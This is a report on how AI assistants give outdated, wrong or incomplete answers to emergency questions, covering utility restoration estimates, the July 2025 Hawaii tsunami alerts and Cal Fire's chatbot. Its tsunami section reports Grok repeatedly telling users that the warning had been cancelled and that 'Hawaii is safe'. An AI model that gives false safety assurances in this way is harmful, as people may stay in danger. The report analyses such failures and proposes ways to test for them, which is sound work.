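# Errors and omissions in AI assistants' answers to time-sensitive emergency questions

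## Time-sensitive emergency questions and how assistants answer them

A time-sensitive emergency question is a request for public information that a person needs to act during an emergency or before an official deadline. Examples include when the electricity will return, whether an evacuation order is still in effect, what the gas company's phone number is, and whether it is too late to apply for aid. People have long asked radio stations, neighbours and search engines such questions. Some now ask AI assistants, which are programs built on large language models (software trained on large amounts of text to generate new text).

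An emergency question is time-sensitive when the correct answer changes within hours or days and depends on the user's exact location, and a wrong answer leads to an action that is hard to undo, such as driving home into an evacuation zone. "What belongs in an evacuation kit?" is an emergency question but not a time-sensitive one, since the list hardly changes from year to year or from county to county. Questions about deadlines are time-sensitive even though a date may stand for months, because the answer to "can I still register?" changes overnight when the date passes, and officials sometimes move the date.

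The right answer can depend on the user's exact location. In *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (2026), a small study of wildfire information in Los Angeles County, residents at a town hall meeting said that broad media sources were useful but did not always give the parcel-level detail they needed during a fire. Of the 29 people who answered a survey question about wildfire-specific apps, websites and alert systems, 58.6% used none. Voting information also varies by location. The US non-profit States United noted in *AI and Elections* (2026) that registration deadlines and polling places differ by state, county and precinct.

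Every time-sensitive emergency question concerns a fact that an issuing body (a utility, agency or office) decides and publishes. States United's reason for consulting that body is that the office that publishes a registration deadline also administers it, so a change appears there first.

### How many people ask

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a February survey of 5,119 adults, found that 49% of American adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew changed the question's wording in between. About 24% use a chatbot daily, and 42% use one to search for information. More adults, 60%, said they read AI summaries, which are generated answers that a search engine places above its usual results, such as Google's AI Overviews. Another 10% were not sure whether they had. Chatbot use is lower among people aged 65 and older, roughly three-quarters of whom never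 use them, according to the full text of the same study (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked a representative sample of the public whether they consulted an AI assistant during an emergency. The nearest figures concern news and political information. Pew Research Center's *Where do Americans turn first for information about breaking news?* draws on a December 2025 survey of 3,560 adults, in which 1% named AI chatbots as their first stop and 28% named search engines, which may show an AI summary. In Gallup's May 2026 polling, reported in Semafor's *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026), 7% of adults relied on AI tools "a great deal" or "a fair amount" for news and information, and 57% did not use them for news at all. In another May poll, of 1,892 registered voters, 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots,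 according to CaucusAI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026).

Probably few Americans open a chatbot first when something happens, and many more read an AI summary because they searched. But Pew asked only which source people turn to first, and only about news in general. Someone whose power has just gone out has a more specific question than "what happened?" and may well take it to a different source.

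Use appears to be heavier during actual disasters. OpenAI's *Helping disaster response teams turn AI into action across Asia* (2026) reports from internal data that cyclone-related messages to ChatGPT rose 17-fold in Sri Lanka during Cyclone Ditwah, and that message volume in Thailand rose 3.2-fold during Cyclone Senyar in November 2025. OpenAI gave no message counts for either increase. People send few messages about cyclones when their country isn't having one, so the 17-fold rise shows that some people asked but gives little indication of how many. *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (2026) surveyed people during an emergency, but its 89 respondents were volunteer responders in Sudan, whom the researchers reached through personal networks and did not treat as representative.

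### Training cutoff and retrieval

A language model learns from text that its developer collected up to a date called the training cutoff, and its training data contains little or nothing from after that date. Training therefore cannot provide information about a storm that struck this morning. The model may still give a fluent answer based on last year's storm, the usual length of an outage, or a phone number that the utility has since dropped. State of the Planet, a Columbia University publication, raised this problem for young people who use chatbots in disasters, noting that the training data may be outdated, incomplete or not locally relevant.

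The remedy is retrieval, in which the assistant fetches web pages or other records while it answers and composes its reply from them. This helps only as far as the fetched record is current, and the assistant often reads a stored copy. States United called the lag structural, because systems that retrieve periodically will always trail a changing list. But developers can build systems that don't rely on periodic retrieval. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Disaster Management* (Lei, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the research, describes one approach in which the model queries official alert services directly instead of reading a stored web page.

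### The path of one fact

In an invented example, a storm cuts the power in the town of Harrow Bend early on a Tuesday. At 8 a.m. the utility publishes an estimated time of restoration (ETR), its forecast of when power will return. The ETR is 10 p.m. that day. Crews then find worse damage than expected, and at 3:20 p.m. the utility publishes a notice changing the ETR to noon on Thursday. The utility adds in the notice that a house with a torn-off service mast, the pipe that brings the supply wire in at the roof, will stay without power until an electrician has repaired it. The notice's issue time, which is when the issuing body published it, is 3:20 p.m. At 6 p.m. a resident of Mill Lane asks an assistant, "When will my power be back, and what number do I call?"

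The resident gets the right answer only if the new estimate passes from the crew to the utility's control room, then to its web page or alert feed (a stream of notices that other software can read), then usually to a search index, and then into the assistant's reply. It can be delayed or corrupted at each step.

An emergency agency's own chatbot can give outdated information. In June 2025, CalMatters journalists asked the chatbot of Cal Fire, California's state fire agency, whether the Ranch Fire in San Bernardino County was contained. According to The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025), the chatbot gave a "latest" figure of 50%, which was six days old. The fire was by then 85% contained. R Street Institute's *Cal Fire's 'innovation theater' creates a chatbot safety risk* argues that the problem arose before the information reached the AI, and that Cal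 Fire needed a real-time link between its field operations and its public website. That may be right, but the chatbot would have given the same answer if it had used an old copy of an up-to-date web page. A user can't tell from the reply which of these happened.

An assistant that faithfully repeats official information can still pass on an error, because the issuing body may have published something false. After Hurricane Isaias reached the Gulf Coast in October 2026, a county emergency manager in Alabama used a chatbot to make a graphic of where a "sting jet" of high winds might strike, then published it. The graphic was inaccurate. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) attributes the story to Laura Myers, a disaster specialist at the University of Alabama, who had heard it from a meteorologist.

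An assistant may also read a stored copy of a page instead of the live one. Google sells developers a tool that lets its models read web addresses. According to Google's *URL context* documentation, the tool looks first in an internal index and fetches the live page only if the index has no copy. It therefore reads a brand-new page live. A utility's outage page is far more likely to be in the index, because it may have kept the same address for years, even though its contents change by the hour. Google warns on Google Cloud's *URL context* page that the index may not be up to date and some information may be stale.

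Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation similarly warns that the tool keeps copies of fetched pages, so the content may not be the latest version at that address. Each result includes the retrieval time, which is easy to confuse with the time the information was issued. A page fetched at 5:58 p.m. can still contain the estimate from 8 a.m. Developers build these tools into their own products, and a company's consumer app may fetch pages differently.

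An assistant can link to the right page and still give an answer that doesn't match it. Classmethod's *Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* describes a harmless case involving size limits in the messaging service Slack. Claude kept giving a developer limits of 101 rows and 10,000 characters while linking to the correct official page, which listed 201 rows and 20,000 characters. Asking again with other models produced the same wrong limits. The developer thought a cached copy of the page was the most likely cause but did not prove it.

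The assistant then has to choose sources and condense them. It may rely on a morning news story that quotes the 10 p.m. estimate, or find the new notice but omit its issue time. The answer can also depend on the user's wording. When The Markup asked Cal Fire's chatbot about an "evacuation kit", it returned a list of supplies, but for "go bag" and other variants it returned only a link to the agency's preparedness site, sometimes saying it was not sure. The resident of Mill Lane may also read a correct answer at 6 p.m. and act on it the next morning, when it is out of date.

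### Four kinds of product

A standalone chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, is an app or website that people open to ask questions. The user can follow up by naming a street or asking when the utility issued the estimate. An AI summary appears in search results, so the user may not have chosen to consult an AI. It answers the few words typed into the search box, which often leave out the place. The search company also decides whether a summary appears. Google replaced its summaries with links alone for many election queries while States United was testing them.

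Some chatbots are built into social networks, where rumours about the same emergency are circulating. The best-known is Grok on X, which wrongly told users in July 2025 that tsunami alerts had been cancelled (Beaty, 2025, *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that*).

An agency's own chatbot draws on a much narrower range of sources. The Red Cross used one named Clara during the 2024 hurricanes Helene and Milton to answer questions about shelters, financial assistance and emergency services, according to Inside Climate News' *AI Can Help Limit the Spread of Misinformation During Natural Disaster*. Cal Fire's chatbot, Ask CAL FIRE, draws on two of the agency's websites. The California governor's office promised that it would provide "near-real-time emergency information" in *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources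 in 70 languages* (2025).

Limiting a chatbot to a narrow set of records helps prevent invented answers. The Markup reported none in its test, only old or missing ones. But an agency's chatbot then can't provide information the agency doesn't hold. In California, law enforcement issues evacuation orders, and Ask CAL FIRE could not tell users about them. Cal Fire spokesman Issac Sanchez thought it reasonable to expect that it should, and proposed that when a fire had no orders, the chatbot should reply that there did not appear to be any. That reply is safe only if every order reaches the chatbot promptly, because otherwise it could tell users there appear to be no orders when there are.

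### Kinds of failure

The Mill Lane question can go wrong in five ways, and the names matter because the cures differ.

| Failure | Definition | Example at 6 p.m. on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated answer | A statement that was once true, or that the issuing body once published, which the assistant gives as current after a newer one has replaced it | "Power will be back at 10 tonight." |
| Plainly wrong answer | A statement that was never true and that the issuing body never published, often a misreading of a real source | "Crews have restored Mill Lane," from a notice about Mill Road in the next town |
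| Omission | A missing condition, exception, deadline or local detail without which a user who follows a correct answer can still fail | "Noon on Thursday," with no mention of torn-off service masts |
| Fabricated detail | A specific, such as a phone number, date or requirement, that no source supports | A plausible outage number that the model made up |
| Planted detail | A false specific that someone put on the web so that assistants would repeat it | A fraudster's number from a fake customer-service page |

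Retrieving more recent information corrects outdated answers, but it does not stop an assistant from repeating a false detail planted on the web, which may be the newest information there. Asking for a source does not help much either, because a planted number has one. A number the assistant made up looks the same on the screen, but the user can expose it by searching for it.

Omissions are the hardest errors to score because every sentence in the answer can be true. States United separated accuracy from adequacy for this reason. Its example is a voter who gets correct instructions for registering but isn't told about the state website where voters register. No answer can include everything, so missing information counts as an omission only if the user could fail without it. Leaving out the cause of the outage doesn't count, but leaving out the torn-off mast does, because a resident with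 that damage would wait for Thursday without calling an electrician.

Two other replies, abstention and referral, are not failures in themselves. An assistant abstains when it declines to answer because it does not know the answer, and it refers when it names or links the issuing body that can confirm or supply the answer. "I have no current estimate for your street" is an abstention. Without a referral, it does not help the resident, although it does not misinform them.

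Some cases are hard to classify under this scheme. Suppose the assistant replies that, as of 3:20 p.m., the utility estimates power will return at noon on Thursday, but it returns on Friday morning. The resident planned around a time that proved wrong, but the answer was not an error, because the assistant quoted the current official forecast, called it an estimate and gave its issue time. The fair test is whether the answer matched what the issuing body had published when the assistant replied, since nobody could have checked it then against the actual restoration time.

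Small changes in wording or timing can change how an answer is judged. "Your power will be back at noon on Thursday" doesn't say that the time is a forecast, and this counts as an omission because the resident may rely on it and turn down a place to stay. If on Wednesday evening the utility moves its estimate to Friday, and the assistant still says Thursday the next morning, the answer is outdated, even though the same words were a good answer on Tuesday.

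## Power restoration times

A user who asks "When will my power be back?" is asking for a forecast, and usually the best an assistant can do is report the utility's latest one. The reliability of that forecast depends on how the utility made it. In the Mill Lane example, one inspection of the damage changed the estimate by 38 hours.

### How a utility makes an estimate

NYSEG's *Estimated Restoration Times* describes how the New York electricity company usually estimates when power will return. On an ordinary day, it bases the first estimate on the average time for similar past repairs. The company may change that estimate after a crew arrives, finds the cause and reports how long the repair will take. If NYSEG knows about an outage but has not finished investigating it, it may show "assessing". After a severe storm, the company first surveys the damage and makes downed wires safe, then forecasts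 a restoration time for large parts of its territory.

The first restoration estimate contains very little information about the fault. Someone who checks it ten minutes after the power goes out learns roughly how long similar outages tend to last. An assistant that repeats the estimate usually can't tell the user whether a crew has reached the site yet.

After a big storm, a utility can make a rough forecast with simple arithmetic. Wanik and colleagues, who studied three storms in Connecticut, give the formula in *Estimated Time of Restoration (ETR) Guidance for Electric Distribution Networks*:

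restoration time in days = outages ÷ (crews × repairs per crew per day)

An "outage" here is a place where a crew has to make a repair, and one outage can cut off power to many customers. A storm in October 2011 caused about 26,000 outages and left 807,000 customers without power at its peak, or about 31 customers per outage.

Suppose a storm causes 6,000 outages, and the utility has 500 crews that each make 4 repairs a day, so the work takes 3 days. If inspectors discover another 3,000 outages, the whole job takes 4.5 days at the same pace. Four repairs per crew per day is a generous assumption. Wanik and colleagues calculated that 1,345 crews working at a fast pace would have needed seven days to clear the October storm's 26,132 outages, or about 2.8 repairs per crew per day. At that rate, even the original 6,000 outages would take 4.3 days.

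All the inputs to a restoration estimate can change during repairs. Crews and customers keep finding more outages, so the utility doesn't know the total number until it has repaired them all. Crews from other regions can take one to five days to arrive after a hurricane. Repairs tend to go slowly at first, while crews clear roads and make wires safe.

The formula was fairly accurate in hindsight. Using the median repair rate from the other two storms, it came within a day of the actual restoration time for Hurricane Sandy, which took 9 days, and for the October storm, which took 11. Restoration after Storm Irene took longer than even the slowest forecast based on its outage count. But Wanik and colleagues used the actual number of crews on each day. A utility forecasting on the first night has to guess that number, so its errors will probably be larger.

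### Territory, zone and address

NYSEG publishes global estimates for its whole service area, regional estimates for clusters of neighbouring towns, and local estimates for individual towns or neighbourhoods. Where it has a local estimate, it gives customers a time for their own account. Wanik and colleagues' formula produces only a global estimate. An assistant that doesn't know the user's street may quote the global estimate to someone whose local estimate is a day earlier or later, and both can be official and current.

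The Code of Maryland Regulations' *Estimated Times of Restoration and Associated Messaging*, in the version current in January 2025, counts a utility's estimate as accurate if at least 90% of the affected customers have power by the last applicable time the utility gave them. The utility should normally issue a global estimate within 24 hours after the cause of a major outage has ended. It must also issue a zonal estimate once it can tell when at least 90% of the affected customers in a zone will have power again. It reviews both estimates at least every 24 hours.

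Suppose a storm cuts power to 10,000 customers in one zone, and the utility's last estimate for restoring it is 6 p.m. on Friday. If 9,100 of them have power by then, the estimate is accurate under the rule, even though it is wrong for the other 900.

Utilities typically deal with emergency services, power plants and substations first, then with the faults that affect the most customers, and leave individual customers until last. A house at the end of a lane with its own broken wire is therefore much more likely than most to be among those 900 in the final tenth, and the zone's estimate will tend to be too early for it.

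The rule also scores only the last estimate. A utility that estimates Wednesday, then Thursday, then Friday passes if it restores power by Friday, although its own review after the event should consider how often it changed the estimate and why. This may be a fair way to grade a company with thousands of repairs to schedule, but a household deciding whether to book a hotel needs to know how likely it is to be among the last to get power back, which the estimate doesn't show.

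### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

The storm formula is of little use when a single building fails, as happened on Saturday 20 December 2025, when a fire broke out at a San Francisco substation owned by PG&E (Pacific Gas and Electric), the city's main electricity supplier. Until workers can reach the damage, sending more crews can't speed up the repair.

Exponent's *SF X (Mission) Substation Outage Event* (2026), an engineering investigation that PG&E commissioned, puts the start of the fire at about 1:04 p.m. PG&E's time-stamped log of updates (2025) records a significant outage from 1:09 p.m. The outage peaked two hours later at about 130,000 customers, nearly a third of the city. CBS News' *Major outage leaves more than 130,000 customers in San Francisco without power* (2025) puts the first outage earlier, at around 9:40 a.m., but PG&E later said it had no record of outages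 that morning.

At 3:30 p.m. on Saturday, PG&E wrote that its outage map showed power possibly returning later that day, but that it was "not able to confirm that just yet". A spokesperson repeated this to KQED that evening (*Power Restored for More Than 100,000 in San Francisco*). Crews could not enter the substation until 6:30 p.m., according to Barnard (2026) in *SF supervisors grill PG&E officials about mass outage last December, demanding accountability*, so the afternoon's estimates came before they had seen the damage inside.

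PG&E's figures for customers without power also disagreed. ABC7 News' *San Francisco PG&E customers start seeing power restored after massive outage* (2025) reports that the company's online status showed 95,280 customers out at 8:50 p.m. on Saturday. At about the same time, a PG&E spokesperson put the number at about 42,000.

At 7 a.m. on Sunday, with 21,000 customers still without power, PG&E said it could not give a precise time for full restoration. At 2 p.m. it said it expected to restore power to all of them "by no later than 2 p.m. Monday". Mission Local (2025) reported that Mayor Daniel Lurie told residents still without power not to expect it before then and to plan accordingly. By 4:56 p.m. the number of customers without power had fallen to 12,714.

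PG&E revised its Monday estimate less than a day after giving it. *Power expected to be fully restored in SF by Tuesday* (Fuentes, 2025) reports that at a noon press conference on Monday, PG&E said 96% of customers would have power by 2 p.m. but the rest would have to wait longer. At 5 p.m. about 3,800 customers were still out, and PG&E's estimate for them was now 6 a.m. on Tuesday. Lurie said he did not have full faith in the new time either, but PG&E restored the last customers at 4:31 a.m. By PG&E's times, the longest wait was about 63 hours, not the 72 that some news reports gave.

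The missed estimate would have easily passed Maryland's test if the rule had applied in California and the outage had counted as one zone. The 3,800 customers still out on Monday afternoon were about 3% of the original 130,000. But PG&E had said "all remaining customers", so for those 3,800 the estimate was wrong by up to fourteen and a half hours.

Wrong restoration estimates cost people money. In KTVU's *Power restored to much of San Francisco* (2025), David Chein, who owns the restaurant Sushi Bistro, said he would have moved his food earlier if he had known how long the outage would last. He expected to lose much of it despite using ice chests.

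### What PG&E said about its software

On the Monday of the outage, Sumeet Singh, a senior PG&E executive, acknowledged that several alerts had given customers inaccurate restoration times, according to KTVU's *San Francisco power outage*. On 12 January, PG&E (2026) wrote that it needed to provide more accurate estimates.

The cause came up at a San Francisco Board of Supervisors committee hearing on 12 February 2026. Local News Matters reports that Singh, by then described as PG&E's chief executive, said the company relied on algorithms that used limited data to work out restoration times. He promised to update the software to use more data.

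It is less certain whether the software was AI. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood called the estimates "AI-driven" and "not functional" in *Supervisor Alan Wong Holds Accountability Hearing on PG&E Power Outages* (2026), a press release from Wong's office. But Mahmood was a critic describing the company's system in his own words. *PG&E Pressed at San Francisco Hearing Over December Blackout, Vows Operational Reforms*, a summary on the news aggregator Particle.news, says that executives blamed an "AI tool" and promised more training data and a team that could quickly override it. The summary doesn't name or quote those executives, so it is weak evidence on its own.

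Automated forecasting software with too little data probably produced at least some of the wrong estimates. The software may well have used machine learning, as the term "training data" suggests. Either way, it was the utility's own forecasting system, and the errors arose before any chatbot could have repeated them.

### What an assistant could truthfully have said

Suppose a resident of the Richmond District, one of the last areas to get power back, had asked an assistant the same question several times that weekend. The replies below are invented, but the truthful ones use only what PG&E had announced by the time the resident asked.

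| Time of question | A truthful answer | A wrong answer the assistant could easily give |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 4 p.m. | "PG&E's map shows power may return today, but at 3:30 p.m. PG&E said it couldn't confirm that." | "Your power will be back tonight." |
| Sunday, 9 a.m. | "At 7 a.m. PG&E said it had no precise time for full restoration." | "PG&E expects power back later today," from Saturday's map |
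| Sunday, 3 p.m. | "At 2 p.m. PG&E estimated that everyone would have power by 2 p.m. on Monday. That could change." | "PG&E has given no estimate," from a morning news story |
| Monday, 1 p.m. | "At noon PG&E said some customers would wait past 2 p.m. I can't find a new time for them." | "Power will be back by 2 p.m. today." |
| Monday, 6 p.m. | "PG&E's 5 p.m. estimate for the last 3,800 customers is 6 a.m. on Tuesday. It missed its previous estimate." | "Everyone got power back at 2 p.m.," from Sunday's forecast |
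| Tuesday, 6 a.m. | "PG&E says it had restored everyone affected by the substation outage by 4:31 a.m. If yours is still out, report it." | "Your power is back on." |

Truthful answers are sometimes disappointing. On Sunday morning, the best available answer was that PG&E had no precise restoration time. A resident could still act on that, for example by moving food to a friend's freezer instead of waiting. On Tuesday morning, a house still without power might have had a separate fault that PG&E did not know about.

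To give the right answer on Sunday afternoon, an assistant would have had to choose between conflicting news reports. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that PG&E could not provide a precise timeframe. Newsday (2025) carried what looks like a later version of the same story that included the 2 p.m. Monday estimate. Both describe the situation at about noon on Sunday, so the customer counts would not have helped much in deciding which was newer. Mission Local's article contains both statements, and an assistant summarising it would have had to notice that the statement that there was no precise timeframe dated from the morning.

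Monday at 1 p.m. is a harder case, because even PG&E's log might have misled the assistant. PG&E abandoned the 2 p.m. estimate at a press conference at noon that day, but the log has no entry between 2 p.m. on Sunday and 5 p.m. on Monday. An assistant that fetched the log live at 1 p.m. would probably have found Sunday's estimate at the top. To answer correctly, it would have needed a news report of the press conference or a change on PG&E's outage map. Fetching the official page is still a good first step, but an assistant that saw an issue time of 2 p.m. the previous day should have looked further.

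### Forecast errors, old copies and lost wording

If an assistant told a resident that power would return at 2 p.m. on Monday and it was still out at 3 p.m., any of three things could have gone wrong.

**The utility's forecast was wrong.** If the assistant had said on Sunday afternoon that PG&E estimated power would return at 2 p.m. on Monday, the error would have been PG&E's, as with the late repair in the Mill Lane example. Only PG&E could have prevented it, by inspecting the damage sooner or allowing more time for complications.

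The same reply would have been outdated at 6 p.m. on Monday, because PG&E had published a new estimate at 5 p.m.

An assistant can drop the word "estimated" from a restoration time even when its copy of PG&E's log is up to date. People make similar changes. KQED reported that PG&E "expects" to restore power by 2 p.m. on Monday, but its headline said the company had given a "deadline". An assistant could overstate PG&E's certainty just by repeating the headline.

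These errors can occur together, and the resident can't tell them apart just from when the power comes back. A fair assessment needs the assistant's exact words, the time of its reply and a record of what PG&E had announced by then. Without that record, an evaluator might blame the assistant for PG&E's bad forecast, or excuse an outdated answer because the power happened to come back when the assistant said it would.

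### Missing tests

Nobody seems to have published a test that asked AI assistants about outages and compared their replies with a utility's announcements. There also seems to be no documented case of an assistant giving someone a false restoration time for power, water or gas, in San Francisco or elsewhere. The wrong answers in the table are therefore hypothetical, and nobody knows how common they are.

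The closest evidence is the outdated containment figure that Cal Fire's chatbot gave The Markup. Officials revise both containment figures and restoration estimates as work proceeds. But one agency's chatbot is a poor guide to how often ChatGPT or an AI summary would give wrong answers about a power outage.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. During a long outage, researchers could ask several assistants the same question about a named street every hour, save each reply with its time, and compare the replies with the utility's log, map and press conferences. They would have to save the map as they went, since a utility may overwrite its old estimates and leave no public record of them.

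## Outdated answers given as current

On the Monday of the San Francisco blackout, PG&E abandoned its restoration estimate at noon but added nothing to its public log until 5 p.m., so an assistant relying on the log that afternoon would have given an outdated answer. Assistants can also give outdated answers when the source publishes every change promptly. The alerts for the tsunami that reached Hawaii in July 2025 are a good case to study because the issuing agency put out a time-stamped message about once an hour, and anyone can look up which alert was in force at a given minute.

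### The tsunami warning of 29 July 2025

At 1:25 p.m. Hawaii time that Tuesday, a magnitude-8.8 earthquake struck off Kamchatka in eastern Russia. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Honolulu decides which alert applies to Hawaii. A watch means that a tsunami may be on its way and forecasters are still investigating. A warning means that serious flooding is possible or has begun, and that people should leave the coast. An advisory is a milder alert about currents and waves that endanger people in or near the water.

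The timeline below draws on the messages in the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center's *PTWC Hawaii Messages Kamchatka 20250729* (2025) and on the account by the centre's director, McCreery, in *PTWC Response as a US TWC*. The Alaskan entry comes from the National Tsunami Warning Center's *Tsunami Message Number 3* (2025), and the information on the website failure comes from Aloha State Daily's *Tsunami warning canceled* (2025).

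| Hawaii time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:33 p.m. | The Honolulu centre issues a watch for Hawaii |
| 2:43 p.m. | The centre raises the watch to a warning |
| 3:23 p.m. | Grok's stated time for a cancellation; the centre issued no message |
| 3:27 p.m. | A second US centre, in Alaska, cancels a watch for part of the Alaskan coast |
| 3:30 p.m. | The website of Hawaii's state emergency agency appears to be down |
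| 3:51 p.m. | The Honolulu centre's next message continues the warning |
| 7:10 p.m. | The first waves reach Hawaii |
| 8:09 p.m. | A gauge at Kahului, Maui, records the highest level, 1.74 metres above normal |
| 10:38 p.m. | The centre downgrades the warning to an advisory |
| 8:58 a.m. Wednesday | The centre cancels the advisory |

On Tuesday evening, Grok, the chatbot built into X, told users that the centre had cancelled Hawaii's warning at 3:23 p.m. "after data showed no significant waves", and that "Hawaii is safe". According to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*, Grok made the false claim repeatedly and cited sources incorrectly. Four minutes after one such post, it correctly told another user that evacuations were under way and that warnings were active for Hawaii and parts of Alaska.

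The centre cancelled no alerts for Hawaii that afternoon. It issued or continued the warning in seven consecutive messages from 2:43 p.m. to 9:27 p.m. The data did not support Grok's claim either. A deep-sea sensor had measured a wave of 0.9 metres at 2:03 p.m., which McCreery describes as confirming a major tsunami.

A resident who believed at 3:23 p.m. that the tsunami alert had been canceled would have lost almost four hours to leave the coast. Governor Josh Green was still telling people to evacuate at a press conference that Aloha State Daily reported at 6:15 p.m. The tsunami caused no major damage, and The Star doesn't name anyone who stayed because of Grok.

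### The complaints about Google

People also complained on social media that Google's AI summaries had given inaccurate information about warnings in Hawaii and elsewhere. One critic called a summary "dangerously wrong", but had added "+ai" to the search to make a summary appear, so an ordinary search might not have produced one. The Star doesn't quote any of the summaries, so readers can't compare them with the centre's messages, and the complaints are weaker evidence than Grok's posts.

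Google spokesperson Ned Adriance replied that Search "quickly and automatically updates based on fresh web content" and now showed a dedicated alert feature for tsunami searches. When the reporter searched on Wednesday morning, a small "advisory" symbol appeared. After the San Francisco Bay Area advisory ended, the same search returned only news stories.

Adriance described what Search showed by the time of the reply. That description may have been accurate, but it doesn't show what the summaries contained on Tuesday, when people were deciding whether to evacuate. Google had said in a May 2025 document that high-stakes searches set "an even higher bar" for supporting information from trustworthy sources. Trustworthy sources alone don't prevent outdated answers, because a warning centre's message from last week is as trustworthy as today's but may contradict it.

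### How an old statement gets into a new answer

X did not respond to the reporter, and Grok replied to a complaint with "We'll improve accuracy." The cause of the error was never established. An assistant can give an old statement as current for at least six reasons, and the official messages make some of them more plausible than others in Grok's case.

An assistant may not search at all. Many assistants decide for each question whether to retrieve anything, and without retrieval they answer from training data that ends months earlier. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation After Charlie Kirk Assassination*, a machine-written summary of press coverage, reports that some chatbots denied the shooting of the US activist after he was killed in September 2025. One headline it lists includes the words "Still Alive", which had been true a few days before. A lack of retrieval could have caused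 such denials, but the summary doesn't establish why the chatbots got it wrong. Grok probably had some current material, because training data alone could not have included evacuations that began the same afternoon.

Retrieval can also return an old page about a similar event. Ten days earlier, on 19 July, a magnitude-7.4 earthquake off Kamchatka had led the same centre to issue a tsunami watch for Hawaii at about 9 p.m. The centre cancelled it at 9:42 p.m., as Big Island Now's *Tsunami watch issued for Hawai‘i, canceled less than an hour later* (2025) reported. If someone asks on 29 July, "Has Hawaii's tsunami alert been cancelled?", the older page may be the better match, because search software typically looks for pages that resemble the question. The 19 July story mentions Hawaii, Kamchatka, a tsunami alert and the word "canceled", while a page about the live warning need not mention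 a cancellation. The clock times could add to the confusion, because the earlier watch put the first possible wave at 2:43 a.m. and the centre issued the later warning at 2:43 p.m.

Publishing newer information doesn't guarantee that an assistant will use it. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about false claims, published an article debunking the claims, and asked again. One Gemini model and Grok then answered correctly that some AI-made images of Earth were not real. But chatbots still sometimes made errors after publication. Asking before and after publication is a good way to test whether new information reaches an assistant, although warnings, unlike debunked images, can change within the hour.

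Dates on web pages can mislead too. The Hawaiʻi Emergency Management Agency's *All Clear* (2025) is dated 30 July in its text and 4 August at the top of the page. Software that reads only the upper date would put the end of the tsunami threat five days late. Aloha State Daily kept adding updates to one article, which now has the headline "Tsunami warning canceled" above the governor's instructions to evacuate. The original post, at the bottom, urges people to leave coastal areas and has no timestamp. Retrieval systems often split a page into short passages and give the model only those that match the question. If the model receives the bottom passage without the headline, its answer may tell someone to evacuate after the danger has passed. The headline alone doesn't show which tsunami is over. Neither page can explain Grok's error on Tuesday evening, because the all-clear and the headline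 came on Wednesday.

Sometimes the current information exists only in a form that the assistant can't read. Outage and evacuation maps often load as nearly empty pages, and a script then fetches the latest data and draws it. A crawler, a program that collects pages for a search index, may save the title and menus but miss the data. The assistant then has to rely on a source it can read, such as a two-hour-old news story about the map. The same problem occurs with alert feeds that the assistant isn't connected to.

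A readable page can also go offline when people need it most. The website of Hawaii's emergency agency appeared to be down at 3:30 p.m. on the day of the tsunami, and Aloha State Daily sent readers to an archived copy of the agency's evacuation maps. This was sensible because evacuation zones seldom change, but an archived copy of the alert status would have been useless. If Grok tried and failed to fetch the site around then, it may have fallen back on posts by X users, but there is no evidence that it did.

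Merging several bulletins is a more likely explanation. At 3:27 p.m. Hawaii time, the National Tsunami Warning Center in Alaska published one message with different news for four stretches of coast:

- From the border with British Columbia to Chignik Bay, Alaska, it cancelled the watch and wrote that "no tsunami danger presently exists for this area".
- From Chignik Bay to Samalga Pass, an advisory remained in effect.
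- From Samalga Pass to Attu, at the far end of the Aleutian Islands, a warning remained in effect.
- From the Mexican border to the border between British Columbia and Alaska, it extended an advisory to the whole coast.

The message didn't cover Hawaii, so an assistant that summarized it together with a Honolulu message could easily apply the cancellation to the wrong place. In the machine-readable codes for the coast from Mexico to British Columbia, one code cancels a watch and the next adds an advisory. Software that stopped at the first code would report a cancellation for people whom the centre had just told to get off the beach.

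The last mechanism is an error about today's date. A language model has no clock. Developers usually supply the date with the user's question, but if they don't, the model has to guess, perhaps from the latest events in its training data. It may then mistake an old deadline for an upcoming one, or the alert of 19 July for today's. Time zones cause similar but smaller errors. The text of the Alaskan message gives its time as 6:27 p.m. Pacific on 29 July, and its header gives 01:27 universal time on 30 July. Both are 3:27 p.m. in Hawaii. An assistant that took 6:27 p.m. as Hawaii time would treat the message as newer than two Honolulu messages, from 3:51 and 5:10 p.m., that continued the warning.

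Grok probably mixed up bulletins, either by applying the Alaskan cancellation to Hawaii or by confusing the two Kamchatka earthquakes. The Alaskan message came out just four minutes after the supposed cancellation, and the Honolulu centre did cancel an alert for Hawaii on the night of the earlier earthquake. But both cancellations ended a watch, not a warning, and neither happened at 3:23 p.m. Grok may have made up that time or copied it from a user's post. It answered correctly four minutes later, which suggests that it had access to accurate information but didn't use it consistently.

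Grok's answer was outdated if it relied on the cancellation of 19 July. If Grok instead misapplied the Alaskan message, the answer was plainly wrong, because nobody had ever published such a statement about Hawaii. Determining the cause would require a record of the pages and posts that Grok retrieved for each reply.

### The test of Ask CAL FIRE

Outdated answers are easier to trace to their source in CalMatters' test of Ask CAL FIRE, because the chatbot uses only two websites and Cal Fire keeps its old fire updates online. The chatbot said the Ranch Fire in San Bernardino County was 50% contained when it was 85% contained. It dated the 50% figure to 10 June 2025, and The Markup described the figure as six days out of date.

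Official updates suggest that the 50% containment figure was newer than the date the chatbot gave it. The fire started on the afternoon of 10 June. CAL FIRE's *Incident Update Ranch Fire* (2025) put containment at 10% at 9:54 the next morning, so it can't have been 50% on the 10th. Containment reached 50% by the evening of Thursday 12 June, according to KABC's *Apple Valley brush fire 50% contained; evacuation orders lifted* (2025). If the journalists asked on 16 June, six days after the date in the reply, the figure was probably about four days old.

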